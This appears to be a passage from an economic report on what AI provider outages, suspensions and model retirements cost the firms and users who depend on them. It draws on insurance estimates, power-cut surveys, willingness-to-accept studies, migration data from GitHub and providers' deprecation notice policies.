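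Daoudi was at least trying to count the right thing, the work people couldn't do. But the US economy produces roughly $85 billion a day, so even a $200 billion loss would exceed two full days of American output. The true figure must be far lower, since most people went to work that Monday and did their jobs.

CyberCube's range is wide because it made the estimate three days after the outage, before it knew how many firms would claim. It thought that the outage had affected nearly 70,000 organizations, including over 2,000 large ones, so the range averages $540 to $8,300 per organization. CyberCube expected the result to fall near the low end, and Insurance Journal's *CyberCube* (2025) gave about $40 million as the likely figure, partly because the outage was short and companies might therefore decide that a claim was "not worth the hassle". CyberCube also expected AWS to reimburse customers.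 Both unclaimed and reimbursed losses reduce what insurers pay, but only reimbursement reduces the external cost, because unclaimed losses still count toward it.

Parametrix's estimate comes closest to what dependents lost, although it covers only US companies and Parametrix explained its data much more fully than its formula. CyberCube's low figure is 6% to 8% of Parametrix's estimate. That gap is about what one would expect if most policies had waiting periods of 8 to 12 hours, as Parametrix reported. Parametrix has an interest in reporting this because it sells an alternative, parametric insurance, which pays an agreed sum once a monitored service has been down for a set time. Those policies also exclude short outages. According to CIR Magazine's *AWS outage could cost US businesses up to £560m*, Parametrix's cover for this AWS region typically starts after three hours or more, though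 sometimes after one. Parametrix measured the severe first phase of the outage at 2 hours and 36 minutes.

Parametrix's estimates for the two events show that the number of affected services is a poor guide to financial loss. About 2,100 of the providers it monitored, or some 30%, had disruptions during the AWS outage. That was three times as many as on the day of the CrowdStrike update, yet Parametrix estimated the loss from the AWS outage at only about a tenth of the loss from the CrowdStrike update. The AWS outage began at night and ended without anyone having to visit the affected machines. An AI outage would probably also end without such visits, since those who depend on the service usually have nothing of their own to repair.

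### NotPetya and the customers of the firms it hit

None of these estimates measures how losses spread to the customers of the firms whose systems failed. The best measurement of this spread after a digital failure comes from the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack. *Pirates without borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2023) found that the customers of the firms hit by the attack lost about four times as much profit as those firms did.

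Crosignani and colleagues identified the companies that the malware had directly disabled, used records of business relationships to find those companies' customers, and compared these customers with similar firms that had no such supplier. In an earlier version of their paper, they reported that the customers' revenue and profitability fell relative to the comparison firms. It is fairly safe to attribute this difference to the attack, because the customers had not caught the malware themselves and had no reason to expect that a program for filing Ukrainian taxes would cut off their supplies.

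Customers lost more if they had fewer alternative suppliers or if their suppliers made specialized products. This matches the evidence from natural disasters and suggests that F, the share of work a fallback covers, matters a great deal after digital failures too. Affected customers drew on their cash and borrowed more, mainly through bank credit lines, which helped them maintain investment and employment. Smaller firms without a credit line might have fared worse. The attack also changed supply chains permanently, as some customers replaced the suppliers that had failed.

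The ratio of four is higher than the 2.4 that Barrot and Sauvagnat found for natural disasters, but their ratio compares lost sales rather than lost profits. Lost profits are better for estimating external costs, because a firm that keeps paying its staff loses about as much profit as value added.

Applying the ratio to AI requires deciding which firm counts as directly hit. In the invented example used for the cost formula, three direct customers together paid the provider $1,000 an hour and lost $280,000 during an eight-hour outage. If the provider is the firm directly hit, it loses at most $8,000, and multiplying by four gives $32,000 for everyone downstream, far less than its direct customers alone lost. If the direct customers are the firms hit, the ratio gives $1.1 million for the firms that buy from them. The second reading is closer to the study, because NotPetya stopped shipping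 lines and manufacturers that other companies depended on for deliveries and physical goods.

Even so, $1.1 million is probably much too high for an eight-hour outage. NotPetya destroyed data, and some victims needed weeks to rebuild their systems, long enough for their customers to run out of parts. When a software firm loses its AI model for a morning, many of its customers won't notice. The ratio may be a reasonable guess for a suspension of several weeks if the firm has no good replacement, but the study gives no direct evidence about AI.

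### Scenarios for the failure of an AI provider

Modellers have recently begun to describe what would happen to insurers if a large AI provider failed. In the most detailed example here, *AI Catastrophe Risk* (CyberCube, 2026), Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum sort AI losses into six families of events. One is the failure of a supplier, which includes an outage at Anthropic or another model developer, a fault in the computers that run the models, and the withdrawal of a model, whether the developer retires it or somebody revokes access. Their example of a withdrawal is the US government's intervention of June 2026, which took Anthropic's Fable 5 model off the market for several weeks. They warn that such an event could affect all users of a model at once.

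However, the scenarios identify events an insurer should consider without giving a loss figure or any assumption about fallbacks. This is a serious gap because the loss from each event depends heavily on whether customers can move to another model.

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each of which would lose $10,000 of value added for every hour without AI and could make none of it up later. Each policy covers losses after the first eight hours of an outage. In the second row, rival providers have spare capacity for only 15% of the displaced work, as in the earlier example of a provider that handled 40% of all requests.

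| Share of work that fallbacks cover | Loss in 6 hours | Loss in 24 hours | Insured part of the 24-hour loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $12 million | $48 million | $32 million |
| 15% | $51 million | $204 million | $136 million |
| 0% | $60 million | $240 million | $160 million |

If an insurer used 80% in its model because most firms reported having a fallback, and rival providers then ran out of capacity, it would have estimated less than a quarter of the actual loss. This problem is milder for cloud modellers because customers can reserve servers at a second host in advance. Few firms are likely to pay a rival AI provider to keep enough capacity idle for them.

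The insured loss from a six-hour outage is zero in every row. This would be the usual result for AI, because the disruptions in Wu's registry that lasted between 1 and 24 hours averaged 3.6 hours. On September 3, 2026, Claude, Grok and ChatGPT all recovered well within eight hours, so a standard policy would have paid nothing, and only Grok's outage would have outlasted a three-hour waiting period. Yet a firm that suffers five six-hour outages in a year loses 30 hours of service. Actuaries call small insurance catastrophes "kitty cats" and worry that several could add up in one year, but losses from outages shorter than the waiting period don't appear in insurers' records. Those records will therefore contain little about ordinary AI outages, however many there are.

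Insurers may eventually sell cover with shorter waiting periods. Parametrix has extended its monitoring to services like ChatGPT, partly so that insurers can offer parametric policies for AI outages. Such policies would produce good data on downtime but not on losses, because they pay an agreed sum regardless of how much the customer lost.

The insurance models fit outages better than suspensions or retirements. Actuaries have suggested that losses from cyber events have a ceiling because the events are reversible, an argument that Actuarial Review attributes to the researcher Tom Johansmeyer. Engineers restore the data or the servers, and business resumes. But a model withdrawn on purpose may never come back. It is also unclear who would pay for the losses. A policy that covers a supplier's system failure may not cover losses if the supplier or a government deliberately shuts down a working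 system. Laux and colleagues leave each insurer to work out which of its policies apply.

Other insurance work on AI outages is at a similarly early stage. In mid-2025 the Lloyd's Market Association asked its members to score several AI scenarios out of five for viability and for magnitude. One scenario was an AI malfunction that caused downtime and business interruption. Almost all the respondents were underwriters, so the scores reflect professional judgment, but they can't be converted into dollars. In its threat briefing for the first half of 2026, CyberCube urged modellers to start including AI, and said they would need to model failures of AI providers explicitly if businesses came to depend on AI for core operations.

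More experience would narrow the estimates only somewhat. Lloyd's, the London insurance market, had years of cloud outages to draw on in 2017, yet it estimated that an extreme one would cost the world between $15 billion and $121 billion, an eightfold range. For AI, the main obstacle is a lack of information about those who depend on it. Laux and colleagues point out that an outside scan can show that a company uses Claude but can't easily show what for. They would also want to know whether the AI assists employees or replaces them. This matters for fallbacks, since a company that still employs the people who used to do the work can go back to doing it by hand.

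Insurers can ask their customers such questions when they sell a policy. But Laux and colleagues expect even well-intentioned answers to be wrong or incomplete, because companies use AI so widely and change how they use it quickly. They propose more frequent observation of what happens inside a customer's network, which would require the customer's consent.

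## Surveys and stated values: asking users what an interruption costs

Researchers can ask people how much a lost hour of service mattered to them. Insurers' models, which start from a firm's revenue, and outage studies, which start from what people stopped doing, don't show this. Economists call answers about hypothetical choices stated preferences, as opposed to the preferences people reveal when they spend money. American utilities have surveyed customers about power cuts since at least 1989, so electricity is a good case for judging how well the method works.

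### What a power cut costs

The value of lost load is the cost to users of each unit of electricity they needed but did not get. If an outage costs a bakery $500, and the bakery would have used 10 kilowatt-hours (kWh) in that time, its value of lost load is $50 per kWh.

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory runs a free online tool, the Interruption Cost Estimate Calculator, that predicts these costs from surveys. *ICE Calculator 2* (Larsen, Carney and Eto, 2026) describes the latest round of surveys, which gathered usable answers from 4,156 households and 5,287 businesses and other organizations between December 2022 and June 2025. Each respondent considered three outages of different lengths, all starting without warning on a summer weekday, and then the same outages with a detail changed, such as advance warning, a winter day or a weekend.

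Businesses listed their costs item by item, and the researchers combined them as

cost = lost production + extra costs − savings

Lost production excludes output the business recovers later, but the overtime needed to recover it counts as an extra cost. Savings include wages and materials the business didn't have to pay for.

Households mostly suffer inconvenience, which is hard to itemize, so the researchers asked them whether they would buy a backup service that prevented the outage. If someone agreed to pay $5, for example, the researchers might then ask about $10. For a 24-hour outage, 84% said they would pay $5 and 27% said they would pay $120.

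| Length of outage | Cost per household | Per kWh lost | Cost per business | Per kWh lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | $1.83 | $20.59 | $548 | $358 |
| 2 hours | $10.91 | $5.03 | $3,571 | $100 |
| 8 hours | $26.62 | $3.07 | $7,708 | $52 |
| 24 hours | $56.66 | $2.18 | $13,878 | $31 |

An eight-hour outage cost businesses over 100 times as much as the missing power would have, even where they paid a high price for electricity (42 cents per kWh). This gap resembles the one between an AI provider's lost revenue and its customers' losses.

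The value of lost load also depends on how long the outage lasts and which business it affects. A 24-hour outage lasts 12 times as long as a two-hour one but costs a business only about four times as much, probably because some costs, such as restarting machines, come at the beginning and because many businesses close at night. Costs vary widely around the average. Almost half of businesses said an outage of a few minutes would cost them nothing, and 8% said the same of a whole day.

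Businesses lose less when they are warned of an outage in advance or when it happens on a weekend or in the evening. Season seems to matter less than one might expect. Larsen's (2025) household equation in *ICE Calculator 2.0* distinguished summer from winter, but the final one in the 2026 report leaves season out.

The surveys have weaknesses that surveys about AI outages would probably share. Fewer than 5% of the businesses replied. The researchers wanted 483 answers from the very largest electricity users and got 35. The questions about cost covered outages of no more than 24 hours and didn't account for how large an area had lost power. For a three-day outage, the researchers asked only what people would do. Larsen and colleagues also warn that surveys are poorly suited to measuring an outage's cost to people who still have power but whose suppliers or customers don't. Berkeley Lab has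 nonetheless used the calculator to estimate that a day without power across Texas could cost tens of billions of dollars. That estimate goes beyond what the surveys measured, since nobody asked restaurant owners to consider what happens when all their suppliers lose power too. For large outages, the lab's researchers are developing regional economic models that use survey answers as inputs.

### The same questionnaire for AI

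An AI survey could follow the business version closely. Each respondent would read a short scenario: at 10 a.m. on an ordinary Tuesday, the AI model inside a product they use stops without warning, and it returns eight hours later. Other respondents would get two hours, or a month. The questions might then be:

1. Which of your tasks would stop, which would slow down, and how many hours into the interruption would each begin to suffer?
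2. What would you use instead, when did you last use it for real work, and what share of a normal day's volume could it handle?
3. How much of the lost work would you finish within a week, and what would you spend on overtime or other costs to do it?
4. How would your answers change if you had 30 days' notice, if nobody could tell you when the service would return, or if every large AI provider had failed at once?

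The first three answers give D, F and M in the cost formula, and any switching cost. The fourth distinguishes an outage from a retirement or a suspension, and shows whether the fallback depends on rivals having spare capacity.

Suppose a translation agency says an eight-hour outage would stop $12,000 of work. It would finish $9,000 of that work later in the week, paying $1,500 in overtime, and save $100 in AI fees on the work it never did. Its loss would be $3,000 + $1,500 − $100, or $4,400. If the researchers had asked only how much work stopped, they would have recorded $12,000, almost three times as much.

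AI services have no good equivalent of the kilowatt-hour, because two requests of the same length can differ greatly in value. A cost per hour of outage for each type of business would be more useful than a cost per request.

A bigger problem is that people often don't know what runs on a particular AI model, though they know what runs on electricity. The survey should therefore name the product, and the researchers should ask the software firm which model it uses. People who have never been without their AI tools for a day may also underestimate what an outage would cost them. Households put the cost of a 24-hour power cut at about $57 if they had recently had one, compared with $46 if they hadn't.

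### How much people want for giving up AI

In *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-being*, Brynjolfsson, Eggers and Collis (2018) explored valuing online services by asking people how much money they would accept to lose access to them. Somebody who gives up a service also stops paying for it, so the answer measures consumer surplus, the value users get beyond the price.

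Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, applied the method to AI chatbots. In March 2026 they asked 1,908 American users whether they would give up all such tools for one month, starting the next morning, for a sum of money. Each person saw one offer, chosen at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The economists estimated from the share who accepted each amount that the average user would want $124.50 and the median user about $11.

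The average is 11 times the median because a minority of users value AI very highly. About 12% refused even $500. If the calculation values their access at $500 each, they account for $60 of the $124.50 average. The economists capped values at $500, so the true average could be much higher. To estimate outage costs, it would be more useful to find out who these people are and what they do with AI than to refine the median.

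Multiplying the average valuation by 115 million users and 12 months gives $172 billion a year. The July 2026 update in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* raised the total to $183 billion. The increase came entirely from having more users, as the average had fallen slightly. Collis and Brynjolfsson's first estimate was $97 billion for 2024, about 14 times what four leading companies earned from generative AI in the US that year, according to Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025).

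The respondents were imagining the loss of every AI tool at once, so $172 billion a year, or about $470 million a day, is not an estimate of what American users lose when one provider fails. In that case, many users can switch to another tool. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that people who used several tools did not value access significantly more than others did, which they take as a possible sign that the tools are close substitutes for the average user.

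It is also hard to estimate the value of a day from a monthly figure. The economists think people might need more than 12 times the monthly payment to give up AI for a year. If the same pattern holds for shorter periods, a day is worth less than a thirtieth of a month, because people can put off a question until tomorrow. Power cuts show the opposite pattern, with the first hours costing the most. Nobody seems to have asked AI users about losing a single day, so dividing the monthly figure by 30 could give an estimate that is too high or too low.

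The estimate also leaves out most of what employers and indirect dependents would lose. About half of the respondents used AI at work, but a person deciding whether to take $50 has little reason to count the employer's lost output. Respondents may have overlooked the AI inside search engines and customer-service systems. Since nobody had to give anything up, respondents had no strong reason to think hard about their answers.

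Asking people what they would pay for AI tends to give lower figures than asking what they would accept to lose it, partly because people can't offer more than they can afford. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), the highest median amount people would pay for an AI agent was $8.99 a month, for help at work. To value the loss of something people already have, economists generally prefer the amount those people would accept. The amount people would pay is more relevant to whether they would buy a fallback.

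A different design could put a price on reliability. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) describes an experiment in which people repeatedly chose between two AI plans that differed in price and in privacy features, such as whether human reviewers read conversations. The researchers estimated how much each feature changed people's choices and divided that by the effect of a $1 change in price. They could do the same with monthly downtime. If ten more hours of downtime put people off a plan as much as a $3 price increase, users value avoiding each of those hours at 30 cents.

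### What firms say about their fallbacks

Recent surveys of businesses have asked more about switching AI suppliers than about the cost of an interruption. IBM and Oxford Economics surveyed 1,000 senior executives in 16 countries between February and April 2026. IDM's *AI Vendor Lock-In Now a Business Continuity Risk* reports that 71% said it would be difficult to switch their main AI vendor or model, and that the overwhelming majority did not fully understand their AI dependencies. Bain's *Resilience by Design* cites a Zapier survey of more than 500 US executives, in which 74% said that losing their main AI vendor would disrupt operations. Among those who had tried to switch vendors, 58% said the attempt had failed or taken far more effort than expected.

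The 58% is the most useful of these figures because it measures something that happened. It suggests that F, the share of work a fallback covers, is lower than many firms assume. But a permanent migration is harder than sending requests to another model for an afternoon, and the firms that tried to migrate may differ from those that didn't. The 74% is nearly impossible to turn into a cost. A firm that would be inconvenienced for a day and a firm that would stop trading could both answer "yes", and neither had to say how long the vendor would be gone. IBM and Zapier also sell AI software, so they have an interest in how firms think about vendors.

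Alfi and Cone describe a framework for recording the cause, business area, and direct and indirect costs of AI incidents at US financial firms. It could give surveys of interruption costs a common set of categories, but when Alfi and Cone wrote, Oxford Economics had not yet tested it with people in the industry.

### The $600 billion figure

Splunk, a subsidiary of Cisco, sells software for monitoring computer systems, so it benefits when companies worry about downtime. Its report *The Hidden Costs of Downtime* (2026) estimated that downtime costs the Global 2000, a list of the world's largest companies, $600 billion a year, or $300 million per company. This is 50% more than in 2024. Oxford Economics surveyed 2,000 technology, finance and marketing executives at these companies. It calculated the costs they reported as a share of revenue, took the median for each country, and applied that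 share to each Global 2000 company's revenue.

The survey defined downtime to include slow service as well as complete failure. The table groups the costs that executives reported, with an assessment of whether an AI provider's outage would cause them.

| Cost | Average per company | Would an AI outage cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lost revenue | $95 million | yes |
| Fines, settlements and legal costs | $72 million | rarely |
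| Ransoms, extortion and cyber insurance | $66 million | almost never |
| Lost productivity and overtime | $32 million | yes |
| Extra capacity and restoring backups | $17 million | sometimes |
| Penalties for missing service targets | $16 million | sometimes |
| Public relations and brand campaigns | $8 million | sometimes |

Nearly half of the total comes from the second and third rows, which have little to do with a model being unavailable for an afternoon. The total also overstates the cost to the economy, because fines, ransoms and service penalties only move money between parties, and lost revenue exceeds lost value added.

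Oxford Economics and Splunk describe the survey's subject differently. Oxford Economics' *The Hidden Costs of Downtime 2026* (2026) says the survey covered downtime "triggered by cybersecurity incidents", while Splunk attributes only 32% of incidents to cybersecurity. If many executives had cyberattacks in mind, their answers are a worse guide to ordinary outages.

Every technology executive in the survey reported some AI-related downtime, but this is little evidence of outages at AI providers. The most common causes, each reported by half of the executives, were incorrect automation and model drift (a decline in a model's accuracy over time). The published list of causes does not include provider outages. In *The AI Paradox and the Hidden Costs of Downtime*, Fang mentions AI systems becoming unavailable, but is more worried about those that take a wrong action and break something else. Only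 38% of technology executives said they always found the root cause of an incident, so some firms may have been affected by a provider's outage without knowing it.

Splunk also reports a cost of $15,000 a minute, or about $900,000 an hour. Cisco's *The $600 Billion Wake-up Call* (2026) calls this the average for "organizations", so a small firm could easily apply it to itself. Splunk derived it from the average yearly cost, the number of incidents (60 per company) and the average time to repair them. These figures imply about 333 hours of downtime a year, or 5.6 hours per incident.

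Such an average can be far from the cost of any particular hour. Suppose one of a company's 60 incidents is a ransomware attack that lasts 100 hours and costs $240 million, while the other 59 last 233 hours in total and cost $60 million. The overall average is about $900,000 an hour, but the average for the other 59 incidents is less than $260,000. An AI outage may cost even less, because it stops only the work that depends on the model, and some of that work can wait.

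The October 2025 AWS outage provides a rough check on the figure of $900,000 an hour. If each of the 500 largest US companies had lost money at that rate for fourteen and a half hours, the total would have been $6.5 billion. Parametrix estimated that all US companies together lost a tenth of that or less.

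## Retired models and APIs: what replacement costs when there is notice

Even a firm that replaces a retired model on time has to pay the cost of moving, S in the cost formula. A program names its model in a line or two of code, but a firm usually fits much more than that to the old model.

### What changes along with the name

The software firm in the clinic example has written a prompt, the instructions that tell the model how to draft a note. The prompt probably includes corrections for the old model's tendencies, such as a reminder to leave out drugs the patient has stopped taking. A new model has different tendencies. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) cites research in which accuracy fell substantially when developers moved prompts to another model without reworking them. The new model may also reject settings that the old one accepted. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*,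 the API version of October 2026 returns an error for three such settings, including "temperature", which controls how much the answers vary.

A new model can do better on average and still make errors the old one didn't. Suppose the old model got 900 of 1,000 test notes right and the new one gets 920. The new model may have fixed 60 of the old errors and made 40 new ones, in the kinds of notes that doctors had learned to trust. The firm will find those 40 only by comparing the two models note by note. In *Migrate from Gemini 3 Pro Preview to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview*, a thread on Google's developer forum, one developer reported that Gemini 3 Flash made things up 90% of the time on a simple task that an older model had handled reliably. This is one developer's account of one task, but an average score would not have revealed the problem.

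Some firms also fine-tune a model, which means training their own version of it on their own examples. When OpenAI retires a model, it also retires the fine-tuned versions. On January 6, 2027, OpenAI will close its self-serve fine-tuning platform to new training, eight days before it removes GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 from the API. A firm that relies on a fine-tuned GPT-4o and has not trained a replacement by then will have to use another provider or work without a fine-tuned model.

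Safety checks and regulatory approvals may cover only the model that the firm tested. In the US, a medical device maker may need new clearance from the Food and Drug Administration before making a significant change. Rules about where data goes can also cause problems that rewriting a prompt won't fix. The developer of a family wellness app wrote in *Gemini 2.5 Flash migration path preserving Canadian data residency in northamerica-northeast1* that the app's data had to stay in Canada, but that Google's recommended replacements seemed to run only in American, European or worldwide data centers. It is unknown how often retirements cause such problems, because the evidence consists of individual complaints.

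| Cost | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Finding every use of the old model | staff hours, checked against the provider's usage records |
| Changing code and prompts | engineers' hours, or lines changed as a rough substitute |
| Testing the new model | hours, plus the fees for running both models on the same requests |
| Replacing a fine-tuned version | training fees and the hours spent preparing examples |
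| Repeating safety checks and approvals | fees, staff time and days of delay |
| Different price or speed | change in the bill and the waiting time for the same work |
| Users' adjustment | extra minutes per task in the first weeks |
| Missing the date | lost value added, as for an outage |

Adding up all these items would overstate the cost of a retirement. A firm that would have upgraded next year anyway has only done the work early, and it may get a better or cheaper model. The right comparison is with what the firm would have done if the provider had kept the old model running.

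### How late customers move

Software companies were retiring interfaces long before they sold language models, often with little warning. *A First Look at the Deprecation of RESTful APIs* (Yasmin, Tian and Yang, 2020) examined 2,224 versions of 1,368 web APIs, including those of Gmail and Slack. Of those versions, 251 had changes that could break programs written for the previous version. For 87.3% of the 251, the previous version's specification had not marked anything as deprecated, meaning due for removal. Providers may have warned customers by email instead, so the share of changes made without warning is probably lower. Of 219 APIs that marked something as deprecated, only three sent a warning to the customer's program when it used the outdated part.

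Even a clear warning may have little effect. Kim reviews studies of software libraries, which are collections of ready-made code, and reports that many developers never react to a deprecation notice. One of the studies found that developers never updated most uses of outdated Java code. Ignoring the notice is fairly safe with a library because a developer can keep a copy of the old version, which an AI provider's customers can't do.

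Kim's study is the first to measure what they do instead. It matched 5,139 code changes on GitHub, from 2024 to September 2026, with retirements at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Two people read a sample of 300 and judged that 38% were not real migrations, so Kim adjusted the results. An estimated 82% of the real migrations came after the shutdown date, and the median change came 39 days late.

Among the late migrations in the sample, 40% repaired a product in use, 45% were planned changes that mentioned no failure, and most of the rest removed a retired model from a list. About a third of all migrations were therefore late repairs, so the 82% figure isn't the share of applications that broke. Some failures were hard to notice because the program caught the error and carried on, as in a breed-identification app that answered "Golden Retriever" every time.

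| Type of application | Files changed (median) | Lines added (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Sends prompts only | 2 | 6 |
| Lets the model use tools | 5 | 63 |
| Searches a collection of documents | 7 | 155 |
| Uses a fine-tuned model | 14 | 693 |

Six lines take a few minutes to type, but line counts don't include the time spent testing. Developers may not have tested much, since only 16% of migrations changed a test file. If they didn't compare the new model with the old one, some of their users will have received worse answers.

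Two apparent signs of preparation did little to predict whether a migration would be on time. Applications that already sent their requests through software that makes it easy to change models were late in 70% of their migrations, compared with 72% for the others. The 85 projects that went through at least two retirements were late just as often after the first one, although they made the later repairs faster. Only 8% of the migrations that named a new model went to a different provider. A survey that counted "we can switch providers" or "we have done this before" as evidence of a good fallback would probably set F too high.

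Many GitHub projects are hobbies, and a firm with paying customers has more reason to migrate on time. Popular projects were no more punctual than obscure ones, which weakens this objection a little. But Kim could not see companies' private code, where most of the costly migrations presumably happen.

### What longer notice is worth

Kim found that customers with more notice migrated late less often. Doubling the notice reduces the odds of a late migration by about 60%, according to the adjusted estimate. If 90% of customers are late with 60 days' notice, that implies about 67% would be late with six months and 44% with a year. The unadjusted figures show that individual cases fit this pattern only loosely.

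| Retired model or interface | Days of notice | Share of migrations after shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 60 | 86% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 114 | 98% |
| GPT-4 Turbo preview | 181 | 59% |
| GPT-4 vision preview | 183 | 97% |
| GPT-4o realtime preview | 234 | 71% |
| Assistants API | 365 | 14% |

The last row strongly affects the trend, and its 14% is almost certainly too low. The Assistants API, which developers used to build chatbots that remember a conversation, closed on August 26, 2026. Kim gathered the data in September, so late migrations had about a month to appear. Across all the retirements, only 27% of late migrations appeared within a month. If that holds here, the final figure will be nearer 40%, which is still the lowest in the table.

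The Assistants API also differed from the others in ways that encourage planning. OpenAI announced the closure a year ahead, once a newer interface had the same features, and published a migration guide. Developers had to rewrite part of their programs, which they could not do at the last minute. A year's notice for an ordinary model might therefore achieve less.

A vague shutdown date may also do less to prompt migration. Google's *Gemini deprecations* gave "earliest February 2026" for Gemini 2.0 Flash, but Google shut it down on June 1. Kim found a steady 23 to 29 migrations a week from February through July, with no surge in migrations before the shutdown or in repairs after it. By contrast, repairs rose to 25 times their earlier weekly number after three of Anthropic's short-notice retirements.

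An invented example shows what these percentages might mean in dollars. The software firm serves ten clinics, each of which loses $2,000 for every working day without drafts. Moving to a new model takes two engineers a week and costs $8,000. With no notice, the clinics go without drafts for that week and lose $100,000. With notice, they lose that amount only if the firm migrates late and its product breaks. The table uses the shares implied by Kim's estimate and counts only the 40% of late migrations that repaired something.

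| Notice | Chance of a late repair | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | $108,000 |
| 60 days | 36% | $44,000 |
| Six months | 27% | $35,000 |
| One year | 18% | $26,000 |

The first 60 days of notice save $64,000, and the next ten months save only $18,000 more. A careful firm would gain even less from the extra months, because it would finish the replacement within 60 days. But a firm that needs a new approval might save very little with 60 days' notice and a great deal with a year's.

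The firm pays the $8,000 at every retirement, however much notice it gets. According to trackers Kim cites, a model typically lasts 6 to 12 months, down from 18 to 24. A firm that has to migrate every six months instead of every two years spends $16,000 a year instead of $4,000. Providers might therefore help customers who migrate on time more by keeping each model longer than by announcing its retirement earlier.

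Prices for extra time could be better evidence than invented examples. On Amazon Bedrock, customers can keep using some models after AWS announces their end, at a higher price set by the model's provider. Barking Iguana's *Exam Room · Advanced Generative AI Developer* gives this price for Claude 3.5 Sonnet as $6 per million input tokens (pieces of words) and $30 per million output tokens, twice the original $3 and $15. A firm that normally spends $500 a month and agrees to pay $1,000 must value a month's delay at at least $500. Figures on how many customers paid the higher price, and for how long, would show what notice is worth to them.

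Notice does little for users who need a particular model. In March 2023, OpenAI told users of Codex, an early family of models for writing code, that access would end in three days. Researchers had published experiments that used Codex, and nobody could repeat them exactly on another model. After they protested, OpenAI kept access open to researchers. A year's notice would have given them time to finish current work, but a newer model still would not have been a substitute.

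### GPT-4o and the people who wanted it back

GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 and removed it from the product on August 7, 2025. After protests, OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them plenty of notice before any future retirement, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI to retire older ChatGPT models including GPT‑4o on February 13* (2026). On January 29, 2026, OpenAI gave 15 days' notice that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on February 13. Business and education customers could keep using it inside custom chatbots until April 3, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

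OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Free users had not regained access to it, so the share among people who could choose it must have been higher. In a service with hundreds of millions of users, 0.1% is hundreds of thousands of people.

Yiwen Wu's *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) studied 61,846 posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o, from August 2025 to March 2026. About 22,900 of them gave a clear reason for keeping GPT-4o, and a post could be counted under two reasons. Of these posts, 37% cited trust or a continuing relationship, 31% cited the model's style or the quality of its answers, 28% said that no other model was an adequate replacement, and 11% mentioned personal help or a shared history of working together. OpenAI later acknowledged that some subscribers had needed more time to move creative work and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth. A model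 that scores higher on tests doesn't necessarily provide what these users valued, and value added doesn't measure most of it.

Some of the anger was about the decision itself. Of the posts that gave reasons, 29% mentioned users' rights or the fairness of the removal. An earlier study, *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), concluded that taking away users' choice had turned private complaints into a protest. If so, keeping both the old and new models available for longer might have prevented some of the loss, even if GPT-4o had eventually been retired.

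*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) points to research on companion chatbots that would explain the protest as grief rather than a sober judgment that the new models could do less. Grief is a real harm, but it presumably fades, whereas a writer who has lost a useful tool may continue to work more slowly.

These posts can't show how large the loss was. They came from 6,270 accounts, about ten posts each, and everyone in the sample had used a protest hashtag. Yiwen Wu also had GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the model in dispute, sort the posts into categories. In a survey, Brynjolfsson and colleagues offered people money to give up all AI chatbots for a month. A better test would offer users money to give up one model and keep the rest, which would put a price on what the replacement lacks. The August reversal also affects whether anyone would believe a provider that promises to shut down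 a popular model.

### What the providers promise

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice for standard models | at least 6 months | at least 60 days | "earliest" dates for some models |
| Notice for preview models | can be as short as 2 weeks | no separate period | 11 days in one case |
| Access after retirement | dedicated capacity in some cases | Claude Opus 3 only | extended access for some models on Google Cloud |
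| Keeping the weights | no comparable promise | for the company's lifetime | no comparable promise |

OpenAI has the longest standard notice period but has not always kept to it. On October 14, 2026, it announced that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would leave the API on January 14, three months later. Its policy allows exceptions for safety or compliance reasons, but its list gives neither reason for these models. A user on OpenAI's developer forum complained of a shutdown "without required notice".

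Anthropic gave about six months' notice for some models in 2025, but each of its 2026 notices was 60 to 62 days. It partly offsets the shorter notice by publishing a "not sooner than" retirement date for each current model, usually a year after release. A software firm that adopts Claude Opus 5.5 can plan from the start on having the model until September 22, 2027.

Google has replaced models fastest. It released Gemini 3.7 Flash for general use on August 13, 2026, then deprecated it on October 8 and began sending its requests to Gemini 3.8 Flash the same day. In September, Google told users that the Gemini 2.5 models were "not deprecated". According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, Google deprecated two of them on November 2 and began rerouting their requests on December 1.

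Rerouting prevents most of the lost hours because a new model answers requests for the old one. But the clinic's notes would then come from a model that the software firm may never have tested. Google warned that moving from Gemini 2.5 Pro involved changes that could break programs, and that it would charge the new model's price for requests. Rerouting is probably better than an error message for a homework helper, but an error might be safer for medical notes because it would alert somebody to the change of model.

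Anthropic is the only one of the three known to have promised to preserve its models' weights, the numbers produced by training that are needed to run a model. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, said in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that this went beyond anything he had seen at other AI companies. Preserving the weights makes it possible to bring a model back, but it doesn't help customers while the model is switched off. According to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, Anthropic doesn't keep every model running because the cost rises roughly in line with the number of models it serves. It still offers Opus 3 to paying users of its chatbot and to API customers who ask, but it has not promised this for other models.

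People who use a model through another company's service can get much less notice than the model's provider gives. GitHub's *Upcoming deprecation of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) gave users of its coding assistant 29 days' notice, and GitHub removed Gemini 2.5 Pro four months before Google stopped serving it through the API. The cloud host DigitalOcean normally gives 14 days, though it may adjust this to fit a provider's schedule. AWS gives six months for most models on Bedrock and 45 days for others.

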